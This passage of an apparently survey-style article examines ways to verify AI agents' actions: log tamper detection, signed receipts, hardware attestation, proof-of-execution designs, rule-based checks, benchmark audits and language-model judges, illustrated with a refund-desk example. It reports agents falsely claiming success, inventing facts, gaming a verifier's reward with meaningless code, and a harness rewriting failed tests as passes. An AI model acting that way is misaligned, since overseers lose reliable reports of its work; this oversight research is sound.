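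A verifier that reads the harness's log more carefully still needs a second record. Dai and colleagues asked three language models whether someone had altered a log. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Cruder tampering would be easier to spot, because the researchers had refined these alterations until a strong model shown both versions could not tell which was altered. The models also labelled too many of the passages they cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

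The ledger can miss false tool results too. If a harness shows the model a false result and writes the same result in its log, the log matches the ledger's record of the conversation. Dai and colleagues built a harness that did this, changing failed test results into passes. The ledger still revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because it had also recorded the test program's exit code. It would not have revealed a false detail that left the exit code unchanged. On the refund desk, the payment system's own records would serve the same purpose as the exit code.

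An operator could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, Dai and colleagues compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched. Few operators could offer outsiders a comparable check today. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had only an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, and the other thirteen had nothing similar. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, but the human reviewers who checked other parts of the audit did not check these verdicts.

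### Receipts, and who signs them

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove that the content is true, so the value of a signed receipt depends on who holds the key.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime, the software that executes the agent's tool calls, holds the key. It issues one receipt per call, with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and the time. It also extracts facts from the output, such as prices and names, using fixed rules for each tool. After the run, a program compares the agent's claims with the receipts. It can detect a claimed call that has no receipt, a call the agent failed to mention, or a wrong number. This would expose the missing refund, and the overpayment too if the runtime extracts the amount. A verifier that also had the shop's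 procedure could find the skipped check. The method guards against a model that misreports its work but not against a dishonest operator, who controls both the runtime and the key.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) moves the signing key to the service that the agent calls. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, a payment service would sign a receipt for the refund, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public append-only log, where the owner can later find it. The owner's encryption key is inside the signed token that authorises the agent, so nobody can redirect the receipts to another reader. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt, because they don't have the service's signing key.

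Figuera compared Sello with other receipt projects and found that in most of them the signer is the agent, its platform or a gateway that the operator runs. The exception is Signet, in which the called server signs its own responses. This difference matters most to customers, who have no control over the operator. But if the shop runs the payment service, a receipt from that service gives the customer little more assurance than the shop's own log.

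A Sello receipt normally contains hashes of the request and the response, not their content. The owner can check a copy of the request against the hash but can't read "$120" from the receipt unless the service adds the amount in an optional field. An action that never reaches a service produces no receipt. The missing refund would therefore have none, but that absence is evidence only if the payment service reliably issues a receipt for every payment. Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

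Developers have not agreed on a record format either. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, lists at least four other drafts that specify linked records of agent actions, and states that neither the chaining nor the signatures are new.

### Hardware attestation and TRACE

Anyone checking a receipt from the operator's runtime has to trust that the operator is running the software it claims to run. Hardware attestation provides a way to check that claim. The general design, described in *RFC 9334* (2023) from the internet standards body IETF, starts with a trusted component that measures other components and signs the results. A measurement is usually a hash of the software the machine has loaded. A remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

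TRACE applies this to AI agents. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governing the specification. It also said that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the group from their statements.

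*TRACE v0.1* defines a single signed record containing the identity of the agent and its model, the hardware's measurement of the software, a hash of the policy in force, the class of data involved and a summary of the tool calls. Version 0.1 supports protected computing environments on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, and its developers warn that later versions may not be compatible with it.

The summary of tool calls consists of a hash and a count. Suppose that looking up the order, reading the policy, confirming eligibility and paying each take one tool call. The record would then show four calls for both the correct refund and the overpayment, and three for both the missing refund and the skipped check. To tell the runs apart, a verifier needs the full list of calls from the operator. It can then check the list against the hash to prove that the attested software produced it.

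A TRACE record can prove that approved software ran under a stated policy on genuine hardware. OPAQUE's chief executive, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, overstates this by saying that with TRACE "we can... prove what they actually did". Approved software can still miss events, and an agent running on it can still refund the wrong amount. A measurement at launch also doesn't cover what happens to the software later. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation during operation as "largely undefined". Anyone who relies on a TRACE record still has to trust the chip maker, whoever approved the software, and the software's ability to capture every action.

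### Proof of Execution

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) try to guarantee a complete record of actions by controlling which components can act. The agent, which they call the planner, can only propose actions. A gateway allows or refuses each proposal and signs its decision. An effector carries out the allowed actions and is the only component with the credentials to change anything. A recorder adds each event to a hash chain, and the effector must wait for the recorder's confirmation before it completes a change. On the refund desk, the agent would have no access to the payment service, so it could not make an unrecorded payment.

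The gateway acts during the run, but a verifier checks the result afterwards. It takes a contract (what the agent may do, and until when), the trace and the data needed to replay the run. It accepts the run if these are in the proper form and five conditions hold:

- The run began with a signed authorisation under a contract that was still valid.
- The gateway approved every action that changed something, and the action stayed within the approval.
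- Refused actions had no recorded effect.
- The hash chain and the recorder's signatures are intact.
- The recorded inputs and software versions match the replay data.

Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how likely this check is to accept a run that broke one of the guarantees. If the keys of the gateway and recorder are safe and the cryptography holds, the probability is at most

negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

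The terms are the probabilities that a change escapes the trace, that the run used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock went backwards. They depend on how well the operator runs the system, and Rhodes and Kang don't estimate them. If someone leaves the payment password where the agent can read it, ε_tc could be large, and the proof would then give little assurance.

In a preliminary evaluation, Rhodes and Kang ran a prototype on one computer, where it added about 2.7 milliseconds to each execution. That made a minimal 4.1-millisecond task 66% longer, but a batch of 50 parallel tasks only 4.4% longer. Language-model agents usually take seconds, so the delay would hardly matter. A typical trace of eight events took 1.1 kilobytes after compression, although the inputs needed for replay could add 10 to 100 times as much.

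Rhodes and Kang also simulated two attacks 10,000 times each. In one, an action bypassed the gateway, and in the other, someone changed, reordered or deleted events in the trace. The verifier rejected every faulty trace and accepted every sound one. They say this only confirms that the mechanism works as designed. The simulated intruders never had a stolen key, and actions that bypassed the gateway still appeared in the trace, where the verifier could find them.

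In the refund example, the design catches only what the contract forbids. It would stop the overpayment if the contract limits this refund to $102, and it would catch the skipped eligibility check if the gateway requires proof of eligibility. It would not catch the missing refund, because none of the five conditions requires the agent to finish its task, so a shop would still need an outcome check.

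### Proving which model replied

The strongest cryptographic proof in this area shows that a specific model generated a specific reply, but does not cover the model's actions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes the system, which a customer could use to check that a hosting company had not substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and published the code. The release does not include Llama 4 Maverick, the model it was tested on, whose weights Meta distributes separately.

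A FlashProve proof would be equally valid for all four refund runs. It can show that the model wrote "$102 has been refunded" and produced the text of a tool call, but not that the harness carried out the call or that the money moved.

Generating replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating them normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. The operator also has to prepare each model once, which takes about 39 minutes.

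*Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, points out that FlashProve's proof of a reply does not check the random choice of each next token, and that the proof remains valid if the reply is cut short. If the model wrote "$102 has been refunded, but I did not confirm that the order was eligible", an operator could remove everything after "refunded" and still have a valid proof. Sable's own proofs cover the whole reply, including the rule for when it ends.

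## What can rules and checks of the final state establish?

Even with reliable records, a verifier needs a standard to compare them with. The simplest standard is one that a person wrote beforehand, precisely enough for ordinary code to apply. These checks are deterministic, meaning the same evidence always produces the same verdict. A state check compares the end state with what it should contain. A trace rule tests the order, arguments and frequency of the recorded actions, and whether the agent had permission to take them.

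### The refund in code

For the refund desk, a state check could look like this:

```
expected = copy of the database before the run
add to expected: one refund of $102 on this order
actual = database after the run
PASS if actual matches expected,
     ignoring timestamps and reference numbers
```

The trace rules need the list of tool calls and their results:

```
order:        before each pay_refund, a confirm_eligibility call
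              for the same order returned "eligible"
arguments:    each pay_refund names this order and $102
count:        pay_refund succeeded exactly once
permissions:  every tool called is on the refund procedure's list
PASS if all four hold
```

The four runs then get these verdicts:

| Check | Correct refund | Missing refund | Skipped check | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
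| Order rule | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Arguments rule | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Count rule | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Permissions rule | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The run with the missing refund passes the order rule because it contains no payment for the rule to apply to, but the count rule catches it. Together the trace rules catch all three faulty runs. The state check is still useful because the count rule relies on the payment tool's report of success. If the service accepted the request and the payment later bounced, only the database would show it.

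The permissions rule and this state check would both fail the run in which the agent also cancelled the customer's subscription. The state check would do so because it compares the whole database, but that means it also fails runs with a harmless extra change, such as a note on the customer's file.

Mohammadi's testbed includes a rule engine of this kind, and several developer tools package similar rules as ready-made assertions.

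### How τ²-bench and AppWorld score a run

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe five kinds of check, from which each task uses a selection:

- a comparison of the final database with the expected one
- assertions about particular facts, such as whether a phone has service
- a check that the agent gave the customer the required information
- a check that every expected tool call occurs in the trajectory
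- plain-language statements about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"

Code can't evaluate the last kind. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the retail tasks now combine the database comparison with plain-language statements that a judge grades. Part of a benchmark's score can therefore depend on a language model even when code computes the rest.

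Several of these checks would do badly on the refund desk. A check for required information would pass all four replies if that information is the amount, because each reply contains "$102". *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) scores tool calls by the share of expected actions the agent carried out. If the expected actions are looking up the order, reading the policy, confirming eligibility and paying $102, the correct refund scores four out of four and each of the other runs scores three, so the score doesn't show which fault occurred.

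An expected state can also be too easy to reach. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* cites a report by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that some tasks in the original τ-bench require no change to the database and don't check the reply. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks. A request for a refund on an ineligible item would be a natural example, because the database ends up the same whether the agent refuses the request or crashes at the start.

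The telecoms tasks in τ²-bench rule this out by construction. Each fault comes with code that creates it (switching on airplane mode, for example), code that fixes it and code that tests whether the problem is gone. A generator combines faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The generator confirms that the tests pass once all the fixes are in place and that the task does not count as solved before then. However, in the version that Barres and colleagues describe, telecoms tasks are scored only on these final tests, so an agent that reaches the right state by ignoring the company's procedure gets full marks. The scoring can therefore miss violations like those that Cao and colleagues found in runs that ended in the correct state.

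AppWorld also relies on assertions. *ProST* (2025) explains that AppWorld has 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, and that people wrote several assertions for each task about what the final database must contain. A typical task takes about 50 lines of code, which agents can write in many ways. Assertions suit this well because any program that leaves the right data behind will pass. However, they ignore extra changes, including harmful ones, unless someone has written an assertion that rules them out.

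### Matching every change: the Gaia2 verifier

A verifier can also check each change the agent made, not just the state at the end. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, do this for a benchmark set on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps and 101 tools. Their ARE Verifier takes its name from Agents Research Environments, the open-source platform underneath. For each scenario, a person has written a reference set, which is the smallest set of write actions (actions that change something) that completes the task, and has marked which actions depend on which. The verifier then works as follows:

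1. It ignores read actions, so the agent may search and browse as much as it likes.
2. It counts the agent's write actions by tool. If the reference set has two emails and one calendar event, the agent must have made exactly those, or the run fails.
3. It goes through the reference actions in order of dependency and looks for an unused agent action with the same tool.
4. It compares the arguments. Fields such as an email's ID must match exactly. For free text, a language model reads the task and both versions and decides whether they are equivalent, following guidelines for that tool.
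5. It confirms that the agent had already carried out every action this one depends on. Independent actions can come in any order.
6. If the task sets a delay of more than one second, the action must fall between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the due time.
7. It passes the run if every reference action has a match.

On the refund desk, the reference set would be a payment of $102 followed by a message to the customer. A run that omits the refund fails because it has too few write actions, and one that overpays fails because the payment's arguments are wrong. A run that skips the eligibility check still passes, because that check only reads data. The shop could change this by having the check create an approval record, which would make it a write action that the payment depends on.

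This method is stricter than a state check about mistakes that the agent later repairs. If an agent puts an event in the wrong place in a calendar and then corrects it, the run fails even though the final calendar is right. Froger and colleagues see this strictness as useful for safety. It makes more sense for an email to the wrong person, which the agent can't take back, than for a calendar entry that the agent quickly corrects.

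Froger and colleagues compared the ARE Verifier with hand-written labels on 450 runs. It agreed with 98% of the labels, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, counting success as the positive result. They also gave the verifier's language model, Llama 3.3 70B, all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Used this way, the model agreed with only 72% of the labels, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83. These figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs were successful. The model on its own accepted about 100 of the 310 failed runs, while the verifier accepted one or two and rejected about seven successful ones. Since both used the same model, the improvement must come from doing most of the checking in code and asking the model only small questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as its model, the verifier agreed with 96% of the labels.

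The labels recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to give, so the 98% figure measures how faithfully the program applies its reference sets. It is weaker evidence that those sets allow for every good solution. The verifier assumes that no other write actions would do equally well. If the reference action sends a message through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the run fails. Froger and colleagues try to prevent such cases by making the tasks very specific, but people talking to a support desk are rarely that specific.

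The part of the verifier that uses a language model was also a weak point. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with the verifier's verdict as its reward, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code. The verifier's language model accepted one such answer even though it contained no meaningful information. Adding a check on the style of the text solved that problem.

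Writing the reference sets takes a lot of human work. People wrote 800 scenarios, and other annotators validated each one in several rounds. Software also checked the dependencies for logical errors, such as an action that nothing leads to. A graphical editor made annotation about five times faster than doing it manually, but Meta, which built the benchmark, has not released the editor. Froger and colleagues don't report how many hours the work took or how much it cost. They saved some work by reusing reference sets for another 320 scenarios, which add random errors or put other agents in charge of the apps. A benchmark can use each reference set to test every model, but a support desk would have to write one for each customer and would use it only once.

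### Lean4Agent: proofs about the plan

Some agents follow a written workflow, a plan that divides the task into steps and states what information each step reads and writes. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks such workflows with Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. The paper's open-source tool has three layers, and only the first two produce proofs.

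The first layer proves that the workflow is well formed. In one example, a workflow is meant to run four searches in parallel and have a later step read the results, but nothing passes them to that step. The tool rejects such a workflow before anyone runs it.

The second layer attaches conditions to each step. Preconditions must hold before the step starts, and postconditions should hold after it ends. Lean then proves that every precondition follows from what earlier steps have established. On the refund desk, the payment step would have the precondition "eligibility confirmed", so a workflow without an eligibility step would fail. The proof depends on an assumption called LLMExec. For every step i and every situation Π,

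if Π satisfies preᵢ, the model can produce a situation Π′ that satisfies postᵢ

The proof assumes that the model can do each step properly if it has what it needs. The proof doesn't prevent an agent from skipping a step or paying the wrong amount, so all four refund runs could come from the same proven workflow.

The third layer therefore checks the postconditions against the record of a finished run and identifies the step that went wrong. In one coding task, it traced a failed fix to the verification step, which had approved the fix although some tests were still failing. Twelve workflows in the experiments had a total of 1,460 conditions. Lean or another program can check 1,302 of them, such as whether the agent wrote certain content to a certain file. The other 158 (11%) need a judge, such as whether the run contains enough evidence that a fix is comprehensive.

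A language model also writes the conditions, based on the instructions for each step. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 1,460 by hand and found mistakes in 36, most of which were too permissive. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed.

To test the second layer, Wang and colleagues took two benchmarks and, for each, had five models use three workflows that passed and three that failed. On 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the models solved 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. On 100 questions about AI research papers, they got 36.6% right with the passing workflows and 27.5% with the failing ones. With so few workflows, the ones that passed may have been better in other ways. A repair experiment is more convincing. One failing workflow used steps that had no access to the earlier conversation. When they gave those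 steps access, the workflow passed, and success rates with it rose from 52% to 62% for GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% for GLM-5.

They also revised workflows after failed runs, using the third layer's diagnoses, test results and free rewriting by a language model. This solved another 7.5% of the coding problems on average, though some of the gain may come from having another attempt with access to the test results. All these results measure how well agents perform with better plans, not how often the third layer judges a run correctly, which someone using it as a verifier would need to know.

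### When the check itself is wrong

A deterministic check raises a false alarm whenever an agent finds a good solution that the check's author didn't foresee. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites and desktop software.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Checker wrong | Task broken | Unclear |
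|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%), the agent was not to blame. WebArena's checker rejected a correct list of book recommendations because of how it matched text. OSWorld's checkers did not recognize alternative solutions, and one of its tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, one search engine returned an error and another required the agent to pass a human-verification check.

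WorkArena had the best results. Its checks look up specific records and fields in a business database, much like the refund check. But 24 runs are too few to show that such checks are reliable. If 10% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, there would still be about an 8% chance of finding no errors in a sample of 24.

The overall figure is also approximate. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed. The share of verdicts on those 104 runs considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the model or group. Without screenshots, the models found fewer of the runs that the checkers had wrongly rejected. One identified 8 instead of 14, and the other 6 instead of 10.

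Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't estimate false acceptances. It also doesn't give the share of sound runs that a checker rejects, which depends on how good the agent is. Suppose the checker is wrong about 10.7% of failures, as in the audit, and right about every success. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, the checker has rejected about 2 sound runs. If it passes only 10, the checker has rejected about 10, and the agent's true success rate is about twice its score.

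As agents improve and solve more of the sound tasks, tasks with faulty checks make up more of the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example. Each SWE-bench problem asks the agent to fix a reported bug, and the fix passes if the repaired code passes tests the agent can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That is 16% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

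In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a fix with any other function name failed. In another 26, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

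Passing such a test can be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A pass doesn't show whether an agent worked out the answer or had seen it in training.

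OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

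This second audit also found tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The agent-assisted review flagged this as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and it was the issue the engineers chose most often in 9.4%. The share of runs that the tests wrongly passed could be much lower than these shares of tasks, since many agents may have written a complete fix anyway.

### Without an answer key

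Such mistakes are at least repeatable. If a test wrongly requires a certain function name, it rejects the same fix every time, and anyone can read the code to see why. A developer can correct the test once and rescore every stored run. But even expert reviewers missed many errors in SWE-bench, where each task had a known solution to compare with.

A live support desk has no such solutions, so it needs rules that apply to every run. The shop could require each refund to equal 85% of the order's price and to follow a confirmation of eligibility. These rules would catch the overpayment and the skipped check for any customer, without anyone specifying the $102 refund in advance. They would not catch a missing refund, because they apply only to refunds that were issued. To catch that, the verifier also needs information showing that the customer was owed one.

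If customers request refunds through a form, the shop can add a rule that every eligible request must lead to a payment. But a customer might instead write, "The lamp arrived broken, can you send another one, or just give me my money back if that takes too long?" Someone or something then has to work out what the customer asked for before any rule can apply.

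## How well do language models judge a recorded run?

A language model can work out what the customer wants from the message about the broken lamp. A judge uses this ability to assess runs for which nobody has written rules. The simplest judges receive the task and the evidence in one prompt and answer "success" or "failure". Researchers have mostly tested judges on agents that operate websites, phones and desktop software, so the evidence consists largely of screenshots.

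### Two early judges

*WebVoyager* (2024) used GPT-4V as a judge, giving it the task, the agent's final answer and screenshots from the run, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 300 tasks. With only the last screenshot, GPT-4V agreed with the labels 75.3% of the time, for a kappa of 0.51. With every screenshot, agreement rose to 85.3% and kappa to 0.70, the same as the kappa among the three human annotators.

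The models also rated their own runs highly. As a judge, Claude 3 Opus put the success rate of the agent built on it at 61.6% and those of two GPT-based agents at about 55%. Both GPT judges ranked the Claude agent last. A later check in *iOSWorld* (2026) found no such bias, since Gemini passed GPT agents' runs about as often as a GPT judge did, or more often.

This way of judging has remained in use after GPT-4V. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (February 2026) used it with GPT-4o, which read the final answer and the last 15 screenshots.

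Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, identified two weaknesses in it. Agents' final answers often contained invented claims, which the judge accepted, and long runs produced more screenshots than one prompt could handle. Their own judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. It lists the key points that the task requires.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those that reach a threshold.
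3. It reaches a verdict from the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

With o4-mini as the judging model, WebJudge's verdicts on runs by six agents matched human verdicts 85.7% of the time, and those from WebVoyager's method matched 78.7% of the time.

WebJudge does not take the agent's final answer as input. False claims there can't affect its verdict, but it also can't detect when an agent finds the requested information and fails to pass it on. An annotator for Rosset and colleagues described one such run, in which the agent found the names of some Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list.

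### A ceiling of 70%

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on their 1,302 expert-labelled web runs. At least 30% of the runs that each judge passed had failed. GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page had the highest precision (the share of passed runs that had succeeded), at 69.8%.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because the experts labelled only 356 of the 1,302 runs as successes. With so few successes, GPT-4o's precision and its recall of 83.1% imply that it accepted roughly one failed run in seven.

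Many of the errors came from the judge accepting the agent's account. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

Side effects were much harder to judge. Only about 7% of the runs that GPT-4o mini flagged for side effects had any, so a person checking its flags would have to read about 14 runs to find one real case.

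No judge in that first test exceeded 70% precision, but Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge with o4-mini on the same dataset and reached 82.0%. WebJudge did so partly by being strict. On one of the five benchmarks, it put the Claude 3.7 agent's success rate at 33%, compared with the experts' 55%.

The expert labels are also open to dispute. After an expert re-examined 30 of the runs labelled as successes, Rosset and colleagues considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent was supposed to find the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one showing a phone screenshot. By this stricter standard, even more of the runs that the judges passed would be failures.

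### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft worked with the browser company Browserbase to build their own judge, the Universal Verifier. It splits the work into many small calls to a language model, organised around a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria drawn from the task.

1. A model that has seen only the task writes the rubric and gives each criterion a number of points.
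2. The verifier scores the rubric from the agent's actions and messages alone.
3. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and selects the most relevant few for each.
4. It extracts what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion.
5. It decides which criteria apply, and corrects any assumption in the rubric that the screenshots contradict.
6. It scores the rubric again with this evidence. Where a screenshot and the agent's claim conflict, the screenshot prevails.
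7. It searches the run for unrequested actions with real consequences.
8. It gives an outcome verdict by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
9. It locates each failure in the run and classifies it.

The process score is

points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

and a score of at least 0.8 counts as a success when the researchers compare it with human labels. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes about 65 calls, where WebVoyager's judge needs one.

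Several of these steps correct faults in earlier versions. One fault was that rubrics included invented criteria, which the user had not requested. For example, a user asked for a live music event on the ticket site Eventbrite and for songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the invented criteria, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed. On the refund desk, an invented criterion might require a confirmation email that the shop never sends.

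Another fault was cascading penalties, where an agent loses points under several criteria for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find which member of either of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake when the right answer was Kirkpatrick. The Universal Verifier deducts points for the wrong name but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth afterward. On the refund desk, an agent that forgot the restocking fee would lose points for calculating $120, but not again for paying $120 and reporting it. A run that ends in an overpayment could therefore still get a fairly high process score, which is one reason to keep a separate outcome verdict.

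In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run against it, and the model chose criteria it could see the agent had met. Writing the rubric from the task alone prevents this, but the right criteria sometimes depend on what happens in the run. For the broken lamp, "issue a refund" should count only if a replacement would take too long. The verifier marks such a criterion as conditional and leaves it out of the score if the condition isn't met.

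The two rounds of scoring, first without screenshots and then with them, are meant to catch facts the agent invented. A model that sees the agent's claims and the screenshots together from the start may find support for a claim the agent had no basis for. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had read was 2.8%.

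The search for side effects found that an agent had added a car part to the shopping cart, although the user had asked it only to compare shipping costs.

It isn't clear how much each step contributes. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics account for about half of the gain in kappa during development, but they call this estimate anecdotal. Their published comparisons swap the models but don't remove steps one at a time.

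### Results on 246 runs

CUAVerifierBench, the set of labelled runs that accompanies the verifier, consists of runs by Fara-7B, a small browsing agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and at least two annotators hired through Browserbase labelled each of the other 106. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the 140 runs and the second for the 106. All figures concern the outcome.

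| Judge | Model | Kappa | False acceptances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

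When given the newer model, the older judges accepted fewer failed runs on both sets but also rejected more successful ones. WebJudge's kappa on the 140 runs fell.

The Universal Verifier's very low rate of false acceptances depends on a strong model as well as its design. Rosset and colleagues conclude that its advantage lies in its architecture, and with GPT-5.2 in all three judges, its kappa is well above the others'. But when they ran it on different models, it accepted 36% of the failed runs in the 140-run set with GPT-4o, 15% with o4-mini and none with GPT-5.2.

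The 1% figure also rests on few failed runs. The published rates imply that about 59 of the 140 runs failed. A verifier that accepts 5% of failed runs would have about a 5% chance of accepting none of the 59. The researchers also used the same 140 runs to develop the verifier, so the 8% on the other set is a better guide.

To catch bad runs, the verifier also rejects nearly a third of sound ones. If a support desk had 1,000 runs, 950 of them sound, a verifier with the error rates measured on the 140 runs would reject about 300 good runs to catch about 50 bad ones. That might be acceptable for choosing training examples, where losing good runs matters little, but a support desk would have to pay someone to review the rejected runs.

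A company could try to correct a judge's results for its known errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges on live transaction agents, argues for using a judge's measured miss rate to adjust the quality it reports. The same reasoning applies to false alarms, but only if the error rate is the same on the new runs. The Universal Verifier passed 71.0% of a GPT-5 agent's runs on the WebVoyager benchmark. If it had rejected 32% of sound runs there too, it would have passed only 68% even if every run had been sound. Its false alarm rate on those runs must therefore have been below 32%, unless it accepted most of the failed runs.

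### Does it agree with people as well as they agree with each other?

Rosset and colleagues claim that the verifier agrees with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. On the 106 runs, the verifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.58, while the annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57. However, these figures mix two stages of labelling. The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output, then saw its verdict and reasons and said whether they agreed. The 0.58 uses the labels from the second stage.

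| Outcome on the 106 runs | Before seeing the verifier's reasons | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, verifier and human labels | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa, annotators with each other | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Verifier's false alarms | 62% | 35% |
| Verifier's false acceptances | 5% | 4% |

(The 0.58 and 31% given earlier are averages over three runs of the verifier, which is why they differ from the last column.)

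Measured against the independent labels, the verifier agreed with people clearly less than they agreed with each other. It rejected 62% of the runs that people had considered successful. The claim that it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other is better supported for process. There, the verifier's kappa with the independent labels was 0.43, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.36 or 0.45, depending on how they scored the run.

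After seeing the verifier's output, the annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, about one in six. All but one of these changes were towards the verifier's judgement, nearly always from success to failure. The published rates imply that runs labelled as successes fell from about 30 to about 17. The false alarm rate in the second stage is therefore based on only about six runs.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the results. The same annotator had accepted a list of services at parcel pick-up points because the services sounded plausible, although no screenshot showed them.

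But detailed reasons can persuade people even when the verdict is wrong. Rosset and colleagues don't report a test in which annotators saw equally detailed arguments for a wrong verdict, so we can't tell how many of the 33 changes were corrections. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, fell slightly after they read the reasons, which suggests that the reasons did not settle the difficult cases.

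This also puts WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge at a disadvantage in the comparison, because their 106-run figures use the labels that people gave after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons. Rosset and colleagues don't report how these older judges would have done against the independent labels.

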